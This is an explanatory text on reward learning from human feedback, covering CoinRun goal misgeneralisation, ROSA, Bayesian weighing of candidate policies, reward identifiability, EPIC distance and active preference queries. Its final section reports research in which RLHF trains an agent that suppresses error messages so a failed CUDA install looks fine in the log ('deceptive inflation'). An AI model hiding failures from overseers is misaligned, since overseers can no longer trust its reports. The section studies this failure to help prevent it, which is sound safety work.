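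Armstrong and colleagues tested four agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right, sometimes jumping, without any learning | 55.5 |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1 |
| Maximises the average of the two hypotheses | 65.4 |
| Maximises the hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.7 |

The agent with the human choice beat the standard agent by 12.6 percentage points. Half of this gain required no human answer, since the agent that averaged the two hypotheses beat the standard agent by 6.3 points. That agent tries both to get the coin and to go right, which is a sensible policy when nobody is there to ask.

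Armstrong and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralisation is solvable, which is more than this experiment can establish. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the study covers only one game. The algorithm that generates the hypotheses is also proprietary, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at the right two. That step matters most, because once one hypothesis refers to the coin and the other to the right-hand side, anyone who knows the game can pick the correct one.

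### One policy for many possible rewards

Instead of selecting one reward hypothesis, a designer can train a single policy to allow for all of them. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, published such a method in June 2026 under the name ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions). The designer supplies a probability distribution ρ over reward functions. In the main version, training maximises

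E over X, over Y₁…Yₙ from π, and over R from ρ, of [ maxᵢ R(X,Yᵢ) ]

where E stands for the average. In words: take a situation X, let the policy produce n independent actions, draw a reward function R, and score the set by its best action under R. The policy does well if, whichever reward turns out to apply, at least one of its n actions is good.

Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, one giving 1 for answer A and the other giving 1 for answer B. Ordinary training averages the rewards, so A, B and any mixture of them are all worth ½. With ROSA and n = 2, a policy that always answers A scores ½, because it fails whenever B is the right answer. A policy that picks A or B with equal probability has a ¾ chance of producing at least one A in two answers, and the same chance of producing at least one B, so it scores ¾. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that with equally likely rewards of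 this kind, the even mixture is the only optimal policy for any n of 2 or more.

The method applies to *contextual bandits*, decision problems in which the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward. Its action doesn't affect later situations. A language model that answers a single prompt fits this setting if the whole answer counts as one action. The grids, mazes and robots don't fit, because each move affects what the agent can do next.

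GX-Chen and colleagues tested ROSA on three kinds of uncertainty:

- *Opposite preferences.* A small network produced numbers that one reward function wanted to match the prompt in being odd or even, while the other wanted the reverse. Under ordinary training, the two rewards cancelled out and the network learned nothing. ROSA learned to produce both kinds of answer, each about half the time.
- *Several good answers.* Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, solved mathematics problems under four reward functions that each required a correct answer of a different length. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four length ranges and was just as accurate overall.
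- *Unreliable judges.* Eight judges scored each answer, but only six, three or one of them had the correct solution. ROSA coped better with the wrong judges than ordinary training did, and better than two methods that penalise answers on which the judges disagree. It also did better on a set of competition problems that it had not trained on.

The designers wrote all of these reward functions and set their probabilities, so none of the experiments involved learning from people. A person must still choose the final answer, unless something else can recognise the right one. In the example with A and B, a single answer from the mixed policy is right half the time, no better than always answering A. The mixed policy helps only when the user sees several answers and can pick the one they wanted. The user therefore has to choose after each prompt, while with DivDis and the CoinRun method, a person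 chooses only once.

### How many answers each method needs

The methods ask for very different amounts of help:

| Method | What someone has to supply | Amount in the experiments | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMERL | Trials in the changed environment | 5 | The environment's reward |
| Quality Diversity through Human Feedback | Which of two behaviours is more like a third | 200 for the maze, 1,000 for the arm | A program |
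| Human-Aligned Skill Discovery | Which of two paths is better | 1,400 in the test with real answers | The researchers |
| DivDis | Correct labels | 16 by default, sometimes 1 | Labelled data |
| CoinRun with two hypotheses | Which of two pictures shows success | 1 | A person |
| ROSA | Reward functions and their probabilities | No human answers in training | The designers |

The methods at the bottom do not necessarily make better use of people. A single answer was enough in CoinRun because the algorithm had already reduced all possible reward functions to two. The methods that need hundreds of answers use them to learn what people notice or value, which influences the policies they produce. So when a method needs very few answers, it helps to know how it chose which candidates to offer.

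### When none of the candidates is acceptable

The main objection to all of these methods is that the acceptable policy may not be among the candidates. A rough calculation shows how serious this can be. Suppose a share q of all competent policies is acceptable, and training produces k policies as if by independent random draws. The chance that none of them is acceptable is

(1 − q)ᵏ

In the vase grid, 8 of the 20 shortest routes are acceptable, so q is 0.4 and five draws all fail only 8% of the time. If only 1% of competent policies were acceptable, five draws would all fail 95% of the time, and it would take 299 draws to bring that figure below 5%.

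Training for diversity should improve these odds when the acceptable policies differ from the rest in a way the method measures. But each method can also exclude the policy a person wants, as the margin can in SMERL. Suppose every shortest route crosses the vase, so a policy has to take a detour to spare it. If the detour lowers the return by more than the margin allows, the policy gets no bonus, and the ordinary reward pushes it back towards the vase. A wider margin would let that policy keep the bonus, but the designer would have to know in advance that it was needed. The wider margin would also admit less efficient policies that still hit the vase.

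An archive can discard the acceptable policy after finding it. If the descriptor is the final position, the detour and the direct route fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only the direct route, which has the higher return but breaks the vase. This loss is hard to notice because the cell is filled and the stored policy looks successful.

The optimal policy under ROSA can ignore unlikely rewards. Suppose three reward functions each favour a different answer and have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. According to a formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive, the optimal policy for n = 2 gives the first answer two thirds of the time, the second one third of the time, and the third never. A user who wants the third answer would not get it however many times they asked. With n = 4, the policy gives the third answer about 11% of the time, so the number of samples used in training affects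 which users can get the answer they want.

DivDis and the CoinRun method depend on having the right unlabelled data. If all the new pictures also show cows on grass and camels on sand, the heads can't find independent answers that separate animals from backgrounds. Lee and colleagues add that the heads won't diversify if only one function fits the training data, but that is less worrying because there is then nothing to choose between. Having more plausible functions than heads is worse. If an algorithm had offered "move right" and "reach the end wall" as its two hypotheses for CoinRun, neither picture would have shown the goal the designer intended.

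The simplest safeguard is to let the person answer "neither". If they have to choose between two bad policies, the one they pick will look approved. If they can reject both, the designer knows to train more policies, widen the margin or change the descriptor. Human-Aligned Skill Discovery partly addresses this problem, because each round of answers changes the behaviours that appear in the next. But the agent must still show some better behaviour by chance for the person to have something to prefer.

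The objection applies even more strongly to training a single policy on return alone, because a set of one is less likely to include an acceptable policy. But enlarging the set doesn't fully solve the problem, because people make mistakes. If about three of the 299 policies in the calculation above are acceptable, and a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of the others, the reviewer will approve about 15 bad policies and at most three good ones. Reviewing each candidate once is therefore not enough, and the designer needs repeated comparisons or a method such as Bayesian updating that treats each answer as uncertain evidence.

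## Using human answers to weigh competent policies

Bayesian updating starts with a list of hypotheses about what a person wants and a probability for each. Here, each hypothesis is a reward function. When the person answers a preference query, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis h:

P(h | answer) ∝ P(h) · P(answer | h)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the designer must finally divide the values by their sum to make the probabilities add up to 1. P(answer | h) is the probability that a person with reward h would give this answer, and it comes from the choice model for preference queries. The probability that a competent policy is acceptable is the sum of the probabilities of all the hypotheses under which it would be acceptable.

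### One answer about two routes

Suppose the designer of the 4×4 grid doesn't know where the vase is, or whether there is one. Three hypotheses are equally likely: nothing is fragile, cell (1,1) is fragile, or cell (2,2) is fragile. Crossing a fragile cell is worth −1 to the person, β is 2, and there is no discounting. All 20 shortest routes are competent, and a route is acceptable if it crosses no fragile cell.

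The person sees a route that crosses only (2,2) and a route that crosses only (1,1), and prefers the one through (2,2). If nothing is fragile, this answer had a probability of 0.5. If (1,1) is fragile, the preferred route is better by 1, so the answer had a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If (2,2) is fragile, the probability was 0.12. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.5, gives new probabilities of 0.33 that nothing is fragile, 0.59 that (1,1) is, and 0.08 that (2,2) is.

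| Routes | Number | Chance of being acceptable before the answer | Chance after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid both cells | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross only (2,2) | 4 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Cross only (1,1) | 4 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Cross both cells | 8 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A designer who needs one acceptable route didn't have to ask, because the four routes that avoid both cells were already acceptable under every hypothesis. If, say, furniture blocked those four routes, asking would raise the chance that the best remaining route is acceptable from 0.67 to 0.92.

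These figures depend on β, which the designer has to assume or estimate. With β = 0.5, the same answer would raise the chance for the routes that cross only (2,2) to just 0.75. With β = 2, a second identical answer would raise it to 0.99, but only if the two answers are independent. Someone who misread the picture once may well misread it again, and the formula would then count the same mistake twice.

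The probability that a policy is acceptable also doesn't show how bad the policy would be if it were unacceptable. Suppose the person would lose 100 if the agent crossed (2,2) and a fragile object was there, but only 1 if the same happened in (1,1). Suppose also that 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assume. After the same answer, the routes that cross only (2,2) have a 0.96 probability of being acceptable, but an expected loss of about 3.6. The routes that cross only (1,1) have a 0.39 probability of being acceptable and an expected loss of about 0.6. If these are the only routes available, most people would probably want the agent to cross (1,1).

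### What more answers can't settle

Collecting more answers doesn't always narrow the possibilities down to one reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked what would remain unknown after infinitely many answers. They grouped together reward functions that would produce the same data.

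Suppose a person compares complete trajectories, and the answers follow the choice model with a known β. The answers then can't reveal the rewards for anything the agent is unable to reach. They also can't detect *potential shaping*, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In effect, the agent gets a loan when it enters a state and repays it when it leaves. Take the grid with γ = 0.9 and set Φ to 1 in cell (1,1) and 0 everywhere else. Entering (1,1) now earns an extra 0.9 and leaving it costs 1. A shortest route through the cell enters on the second move and leaves on the third, so after discounting the change in its return is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9² × 1 = 0. Someone who read this reward function might think it encourages the agent to visit (1,1), but every complete route has the same return as before. (If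 the agent can start in several states, Φ has to be equal in all of them, or comparisons between trajectories with different starts would give the shaping away.)

Short clips can reveal potential shaping, because a clip that ends in (1,1) includes the loan but not the repayment. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of clips of every length determine the reward for every possible move. Their proof assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards inside it, but someone who sees the agent stop in (1,1) may also think about where it will go next. Researchers have therefore proposed other models of how people choose between clips. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that a model based on regret makes the reward easier to identify than one based on the clip's return.

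Ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that remain possible lead to the same result for the designer's purpose. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so it does no harm to someone who will train an agent on the learned reward. Unknown rewards in unreachable states are harmless as long as the agent can't reach those states.

Perfectly consistent answers leave a more serious ambiguity, because they show which outcome is better but not by how much. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 4 and 10 to one person, and 0, 6 and 10 to another. If neither ever makes a mistake, they give identical answers. But an action that leads to the best or the worst outcome with equal chance is worth 5 to both, so it beats the middle outcome for one person and not for the other. Occasional mistakes help here, since people make more of them when two options are close in value. (Skalse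 and Abate's theorem that identical rankings imply linearly related returns doesn't exclude this case, because it requires a ranking of all conceivable trajectories, including impossible ones.)

Ambiguity about the reward that was harmless in the old environment can matter in a new one. If someone unlocks a door, the old answers contain no information about what is behind it. Expert demonstrations can leave the reward even more ambiguous, because they depend only on the average reward of each action. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability, and its average reward is 5. Room A could be worth 0 and room B 10, or the reverse. If the action always leads to room A in the new environment, its reward could be anything. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities change for every action in every state, the old data can be consistent with rewards that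 make any policy optimal. Preference queries would have distinguished the rewards of the two rooms, since the person sees which room the agent entered.

All these results assume that people answer or act as the models describe. Skalse and colleagues warn that one kind of data may look less ambiguous than another only because the model of how people produce it is less realistic. They recommend combining two kinds of data when they are ambiguous in different ways.

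### A distance between reward functions

Two rewards can also be nearly equivalent without being in the same class. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, measure how far apart they are with the *EPIC distance* (the letters stand for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward to a standard form, which removes any potential shaping. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen collection of moves, and the distance is

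√((1 − ρ)/2)

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and exact opposites a distance of 1. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1.

In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a person prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A in training and appears to have learned correctly. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the person likes least. The EPIC distance can reveal the error beforehand because it compares the two reward functions without training a policy on either.

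A small distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, even if the transition probabilities change, as long as the collection of moves covers what the agent will do. But the limit is loose, since with γ = 0.9 it is at least 160 times the distance multiplied by a measure of reward size. A large distance doesn't prove that anything will go wrong. If every action leads to the same random state, for example, all policies do equally well.

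### Asking only what affects behaviour

In *active* preference learning, a program uses the current probabilities to choose the next question. The usual criterion is *information gain*, the amount by which the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) argues that this criterion wastes questions, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour.

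The grid can show the problem. Suppose there is certainly a vase, in either (1,1) or (2,2), that breaking it costs either 1 or 3, and that all four combinations are equally likely. Suppose also that the person never makes mistakes. The designer has two possible questions:

- The *location question* compares a route that crosses only (1,1) with a route that crosses only (2,2), so the answer shows where the vase is.
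- The *cost question* compares a route through both cells with a detour round both, where the extra moves cost 2. The answer shows whether breaking the vase costs 1 or 3.

Each question rules out two of the four hypotheses, so each provides one bit of information. But the designer needs only the location to pick a shortest route that spares the vase.

Ellis and colleagues let the designer supply a function f(R,R′) that measures how well two rewards agree in the respects that matter. The program then scores each question Q as follows:

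score(Q) = Σ over answers q of P(q) · E[f(R,R′) | q]

To score a question, the program updates the probabilities for each possible answer and measures how well two rewards drawn at random from the updated probabilities agree on average. It then averages over the answers, weighted by how likely they are. In the grid, let f be 1 if two rewards favour the same shortest routes and 0 if they don't. After the location question, the two remaining hypotheses always agree, so the score is 1. After the cost question, one remaining hypothesis has the vase in (1,1) and the other in (2,2), so two random draws agree half the time and the score is 0.5. The program therefore asks about the location.

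Updating the probabilities separately for every possible question would be slow. Ellis and colleagues rearrange the formula so that they can score all the questions with one set of samples from the current probabilities. They also show that their rule reduces to information gain for a particular choice of f.

The function f is an equivalence criterion for rewards, and the designer has to choose it. Ellis and colleagues try three versions, which compare two rewards by the answers they predict, by their EPIC distance, or by how they rank a set of trajectories. The designer can calculate the predicted answers or the rankings for the setting where the robot will work, even if the person answers questions about a simulator. This helps when collecting answers in the real setting would be unsafe or expensive. In tests with a synthetic task, a simulated assistive robot and language data, they report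 an improvement over information gain of 85% at best in learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

An earlier method by Wilde and colleagues also aimed at behaviour. It looks for two plausible rewards where mistaking one for the other would lead to much worse behaviour, and shows the person the best trajectory under each. Ellis and colleagues point out that this requires a way to find the best trajectory for any reward, which their own rule doesn't need.

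How much human answers improve a policy depends on the task. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) tested a method that designs both the environments and the questions, using 10 simulated users. Compared with the best alternative, the method reduced the error in the learned reward by 84% in a gridworld and 97% on street maps, but it raised the accuracy of the resulting policies by only 5 and 1 percentage points. On the street maps, accuracy was already about 90% before the first question because the reward strongly favoured reaching the goal. Most of what the method learned about the reward there did not change the route.

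*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared the aims of reducing regret and learning the reward, using requests for demonstrations instead of preference queries. In a 10×10 gridworld where the agent could start in only two places, requests chosen to reduce regret led to a policy with no regret by step 50, and requests chosen to learn the reward did worse. In an 8×8 gridworld where the agent could start anywhere, both did about equally well, as one would expect, because such an agent needs to know the reward nearly everywhere.

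The same idea applies in medicine. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) has clinicians compare pairs of patient outcomes. The best treatment policy depends only on the share of similar patients for whom treatment is preferable, so the method picks the pairs that reveal most about that share.

### Finding out what earlier teaching missed

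A robot may have seen uneven demonstrations before it asks its first question. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person always keeps the cup upright but passes the laptop at varying distances. Perhaps the distance doesn't matter to them, or they were too busy with the cup to think about it. When the usual model of demonstrations is extended to allow for uneven attention, a feature's importance appears only multiplied by the attention the person paid to it. The product is zero if either one is zero, so the demonstrations alone can't show which explanation is right.

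The robot therefore looks for features that the person may have neglected, and asks about them:

1. A language model removes the features that it considers irrelevant to the task.
2. The robot calculates how much each remaining feature, such as the distance to the laptop, varies between demonstrations.
3. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either did or did not pay attention to the feature.
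4. It works out the most probable set of neglected features, names them to the person and asks for new demonstrations that concentrate on them.

Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a real robot arm by hand. They scored each learned reward by the true reward of the trajectories it ranked highest, on a scale where the best and worst trajectories differ by 1. When the robot named the neglected feature, the new demonstrations raised the score by 0.021 on average. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without naming anything, and by 0.016 when it first showed the person what it had learned so far.

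These changes are small, and they don't show that people gave better demonstrations when they knew the feature. After naming a feature, the robot treated the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about that feature. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature is still useful, because there is no basis for this weighting without knowing what the person was concentrating on. But people didn't find the task significantly less demanding, and only five of the 12 preferred this way of teaching.

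Asking for more demonstrations also relies on someone who has already struggled to give them. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu have the robot ask preference queries instead. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot adjusts its beliefs about the weights before the first question. It keeps its estimates for the features that the person taught well, discards its estimates for the neglected ones, and assumes that the weights of irrelevant ones are close to zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so a robot that chooses questions by ordinary information gain asks about those. The robot can also tell the person which features to concentrate on.

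In simulation, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant objects, and the ten initial demonstrations neglected one or two of the relevant features. The standard method takes the demonstrations at face value. Averaged over all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the adjusted beliefs led to a score 13.0% higher than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four questions in one version of the stove scene. The advantage was smaller when the robot set aside only the irrelevant features, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading estimates of the neglected ones.

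Telling people what to concentrate on had a drawback in the simulation. When the demonstrations had neglected one feature, the score peaked after a few questions and then declined. The simulated people considered only the named feature, so their answers could not show how important it was compared with the others. A robot might avoid this by widening the focus as it learns, but Merker and colleagues have not tested that.

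They also ran a study with 12 participants, who answered ten questions about each task. Both the adjusted beliefs and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation, but their rankings showed no significant preference for it. One participant said they liked balancing the features themselves.

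The robot in this study always had the correct list of neglected features. In simulation it sometimes got the list wrong, discarded a good estimate of a feature the person had taught well, and started from a lower score. The researchers also gave the participants four objectives to work towards. The study therefore shows that people can convey a given reward by answering these questions, but not that the robot would discover a concern nobody had told it about.

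### Allowing for every reward that fits

Sometimes the designer can't ask more questions and has to act while several rewards still fit the feedback. Most methods then choose one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives the designer no idea how much could go wrong. They keep all the rewards that fit, and choose the option x with the smallest worst-case loss:

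minimise over x: max over rewards r that fit the feedback of L(r,x)

L(r,x) is what the designer would lose by choosing x if r were the true reward. The option x can be a policy or an estimate of some quantity. Skalse and colleagues ask whether the remaining rewards are equivalent for a given purpose, while this calculation measures how much the designer could lose because those rewards differ.

Each piece of feedback becomes a condition that the reward has to meet. For example, if a person prefers one trajectory to another, the preferred one must have at least as high a return. Lazzati and Metelli also introduce *policy comparisons*, in which the person says which of two policies is better. If they prefer π₂ to π₁, the reward must satisfy

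J(π₁) ≤ J(π₂)

This kind of answer compares policies by their average over all runs, while an ordinary preference query compares a single run of each. It is therefore a more direct way to learn about policies with random results, provided the person has seen enough of each policy to judge. It still can't capture a person's caution about risk, because the condition compares only mean returns.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the smallest difference in expected return, m, and the largest, M, among all the rewards that fit. The midpoint, (M + m)/2, is the estimate with the smallest worst-case error, which is (M − m)/2.

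They illustrate this with a small road on which an agent passes balls, squares and triangles. A simulated person values these at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. One policy always steers right and the other always steers left, and the true difference between their expected returns is 0.39. The algorithm received one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three trajectory comparisons. The rewards that fitted all six answers gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the estimate was the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. If the algorithm had picked one of these rewards arbitrarily, the error could have been as large as 1.64.

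The range from −0.62 to 1.02 includes zero, so six pieces of feedback were not enough to establish which policy was better. Calculating the range shows this uncertainty, whereas choosing a reward arbitrarily would have produced a single number with no indication of it. Rob-ReL only compares two policies in a small, finite environment, and Lazzati and Metelli say that other uses will need other algorithms.

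In the grid, the worst-case rule would choose one of the four routes that avoid both cells, and it needs no probabilities to do so. But under this rule, a single mistaken answer can permanently exclude the correct reward. The person preferred the route through (2,2), so the condition on returns excludes the hypothesis that (2,2) is fragile, while Bayesian updating still gives it a probability of 0.08.

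Far-fetched hypotheses cause the opposite problem. Apart from the start and the goal, the grid has 14 cells, and every shortest route crosses five of them. If the list includes a hypothesis for each cell that it is fragile, the worst case for every route is crossing a fragile cell. The worst-case rule then can't rank the routes, even if (1,1) is far more likely to hold a vase than any other cell. Bayesian updating works better with a long list, as long as the starting probabilities are sensible.

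### When something is missing from the list

Both approaches can give confident but wrong results if the true reward isn't among the hypotheses. Suppose (1,1) and (2,2) are both fragile, but the designer has listed only the original three possibilities. A route that crosses only (1,1) and a route that crosses only (2,2) are then equally bad, so the person chooses each half the time. A person who minded neither cell would do the same. After ten such questions, with five answers each way, the probability that nothing is fragile has risen to 97%. The eight routes that cross both cells now appear almost certain to be acceptable, although each breaks two things.

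Asking a different question limits the damage, even if the correct hypothesis is still missing from the list. A person who compares a route through both cells with one that avoids both chooses the second about 98% of the time. The favoured hypothesis, that nothing is fragile, predicts an even split, so seven such choices in a row would bring its probability below one half. A designer who suspects that the list is incomplete should vary the questions and check whether the hypotheses predict the new answers.

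Adding a hypothesis can also reverse the ranking of routes. Suppose the designer had started with a fourth, equally likely hypothesis that (2,0) is the only fragile cell. Suppose also that the person preferred a route through (0,2) and (2,2). Neither route in that comparison crosses (2,0), so the answer leaves the fourth hypothesis at a probability of 0.25. Two of the four routes that avoid both (1,1) and (2,2) go through (2,0), so their chance of being acceptable drops from 1 to 0.75. The route the person preferred now ranks above them, with a chance of 0.94.

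With robots, the list usually consists of features, and someone or something has to choose them. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.2 judge which features a typical human would consider necessary, and told it to exclude any whose relevance was unclear. That is reasonable for an apple or a marker on the table. But the robot would never ask about a fork that is someone's heirloom, because the filter removes the fork before the robot looks for neglected features. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot starts with a weight near zero for such a feature and can change it in response to an answer, unless it asked the person to concentrate on other features. In that case, it assumes that the fork didn't influence the answer.

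Other methods avoid a fixed formula for combining features. Bıyık (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can fit rewards of many shapes and estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses a neural network. Tracking uncertainty in all the network's parameters would be impractical, so the method tracks it for only a few combinations of parameters and updates its estimates of these after each answer.

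Flexible models reduce the risk of assuming the wrong kind of reward, but they can only use differences that appear in their data. If the robot records the position of the cup but not the temperature of the coffee, the model cannot distinguish a trajectory with scalding coffee from one with cold coffee. A person who prefers cold coffee near their hand could answer many questions without the robot learning that temperature is the reason.

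## What human judges cannot see and what they assume

A robot that doesn't record the coffee's temperature can't learn that a person cares about it. The opposite problem arises when the agent has information that the person judging it never sees. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what an agent learns from such a person.

They consider the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward function to people's preferences and trains a policy on it. The person sees only an observation of each run, such as a log file, and has a belief about what really happened, meaning a probability for each possible run. The person answers according to the ordinary choice model, but with the expected return under that belief in place of the true return. The learning algorithm treats the answers as judgements of the runs themselves.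 If a given run always produces the same observation, then with unlimited answers the algorithm learns this expected return, called the *apparent return*, instead of the true one. It then trains the policy that looks best to the person, which may not have the highest true return.

### An agent that hides its errors

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs a graphics driver, and a person reads only the log. The agent can then stop, try to install CUDA (Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips) with normal logging, or try with error messages suppressed, so that a failure does not appear in the log.

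The person values the driver alone at 1, the driver with CUDA at 11, and the driver followed by a visible failure at −4. If the agent hides the failure, the person values the run at −5, because they also mind the concealment.

A log that mentions only the driver can come from an agent that stopped or from one that hid a failure. A person who thinks these are equally likely would value the log at −2, whichever agent produced it. If CUDA could never be installed on that machine, the two policies would always produce the same log, so no number of comparisons between logs could distinguish the policies, even though their returns differ by 6.

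The results depend on how often the installation works and how strongly the person suspects a hidden failure:

| What the agent does after the driver | True return (works 50% of the time) | Apparent return (suspicion 50%) | True return (works 10% of the time) | Apparent return (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA, logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
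| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation works half the time, the best policy is to try it and log any errors. RLHF selects the policy that hides the errors, because the person values an ambiguous log at −2 and a visible failure at −4. When the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop. But the suspicious person dislikes the log of an agent that stopped, so RLHF selects a policy that tries the installation and logs any errors, even though the installation will probably fail.

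Lang and colleagues define these two failures by comparison with the truly best policy:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy makes the person overestimate its runs more, and looks better as a result. In the first case, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5.
- *Overjustification*: the policy makes the person underestimate its runs less, but has a lower true return. In the second case, the average underestimate falls from 5.4 to 0, and the true return falls from 1 to −2.5.

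Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. For any policy, the apparent return minus the true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy RLHF selects than for the best policy, because the selected policy looks better but is worse. The selected policy must therefore have a larger average overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, or a smaller average underestimate, which is overjustification.

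Greater suspicion helps in the first case, where the agent logs its errors once the person's suspicion exceeds 5/6. In the second case, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best, because an agent that stops always leaves the ambiguous log, while one that hides errors leaves it only when the installation fails.

### What unlimited answers leave open

Suppose the algorithm knows exactly what the person believes on seeing each log. It can then look for returns that, averaged over those beliefs, explain all the answers. With full observation, comparisons of complete runs determine every return up to a constant. With partial observation, the algorithm also can't detect any change to the returns that meets two conditions:

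- The change averages to zero under the person's belief, for every possible observation.
- Some change to the rewards of individual states would produce it.

Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the *ambiguity*. In the CUDA example, a successful installation is worth 11 and produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the person thinks both cases are equally likely, their answers determine only the average of the two values. Values of 1 for success with normal logging and 21 for success with suppressed errors would fit those answers equally well. If the installation works half the time, an agent trained on those values would have an expected return of 8 from hiding errors and −1.5 from logging them. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity changes which policy is optimal.

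In another example, the ambiguity vanishes. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging reports a failure but not a success, so a log that mentions only Python could mean that NumPy is installed or that the agent never tried. The answers about this log again give only an average, but other logs supply the missing number:

1. If the agent tries to install NumPy before Python, it fails visibly. Comparing this with doing nothing shows that a failure costs 1.
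2. Stopping after Python must therefore be worth 1 more than a visible failure after Python.
3. Suppose the person is 90% sure that a log mentioning only Python means a silent success, and values it at 5.5 more than the visible failure. The silent success must then be worth (5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9 = 6 more than the visible failure.

Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated person in four settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the person's beliefs found it in three settings. In one of those three, the ambiguity remained, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

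They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. When ambiguity remains, modelling the person correctly doesn't guarantee an improvement over ordinary RLHF. In one of their examples, some of the returns that fit the person's answers lead to worse policies.

Nobody can write down a person's probability for every possible run of a complex system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features. In an early OpenAI experiment, people watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. With a model of these beliefs, the algorithm can assign credit to grasping rather than to the hand's position.

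The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs vary enough to separate the features that can vary in reality. If someone believes that the robot in each clip was either both quick and gentle or neither, their answers show only the combined value of the two features. Adding a clip in which they believe the robot was quick but rough would make it possible to work out the value of each. Lang and Forré suggest that large pretrained models could represent people's features without anyone listing them, but they haven't tested this.

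### Judging decisions by what was possible

A person who sees everything may still not judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge it by its regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions:

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

V is the highest return the agent could still achieve from a state. The choice model then becomes

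P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(x) − regret(y)))

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each clip half the time. The first clip ends three steps from the goal and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

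The formula above applies when the result of each action is certain. When results are random, Knox and colleagues calculate how far the chosen action's expected return falls below the best action's at each step, then add up these differences. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

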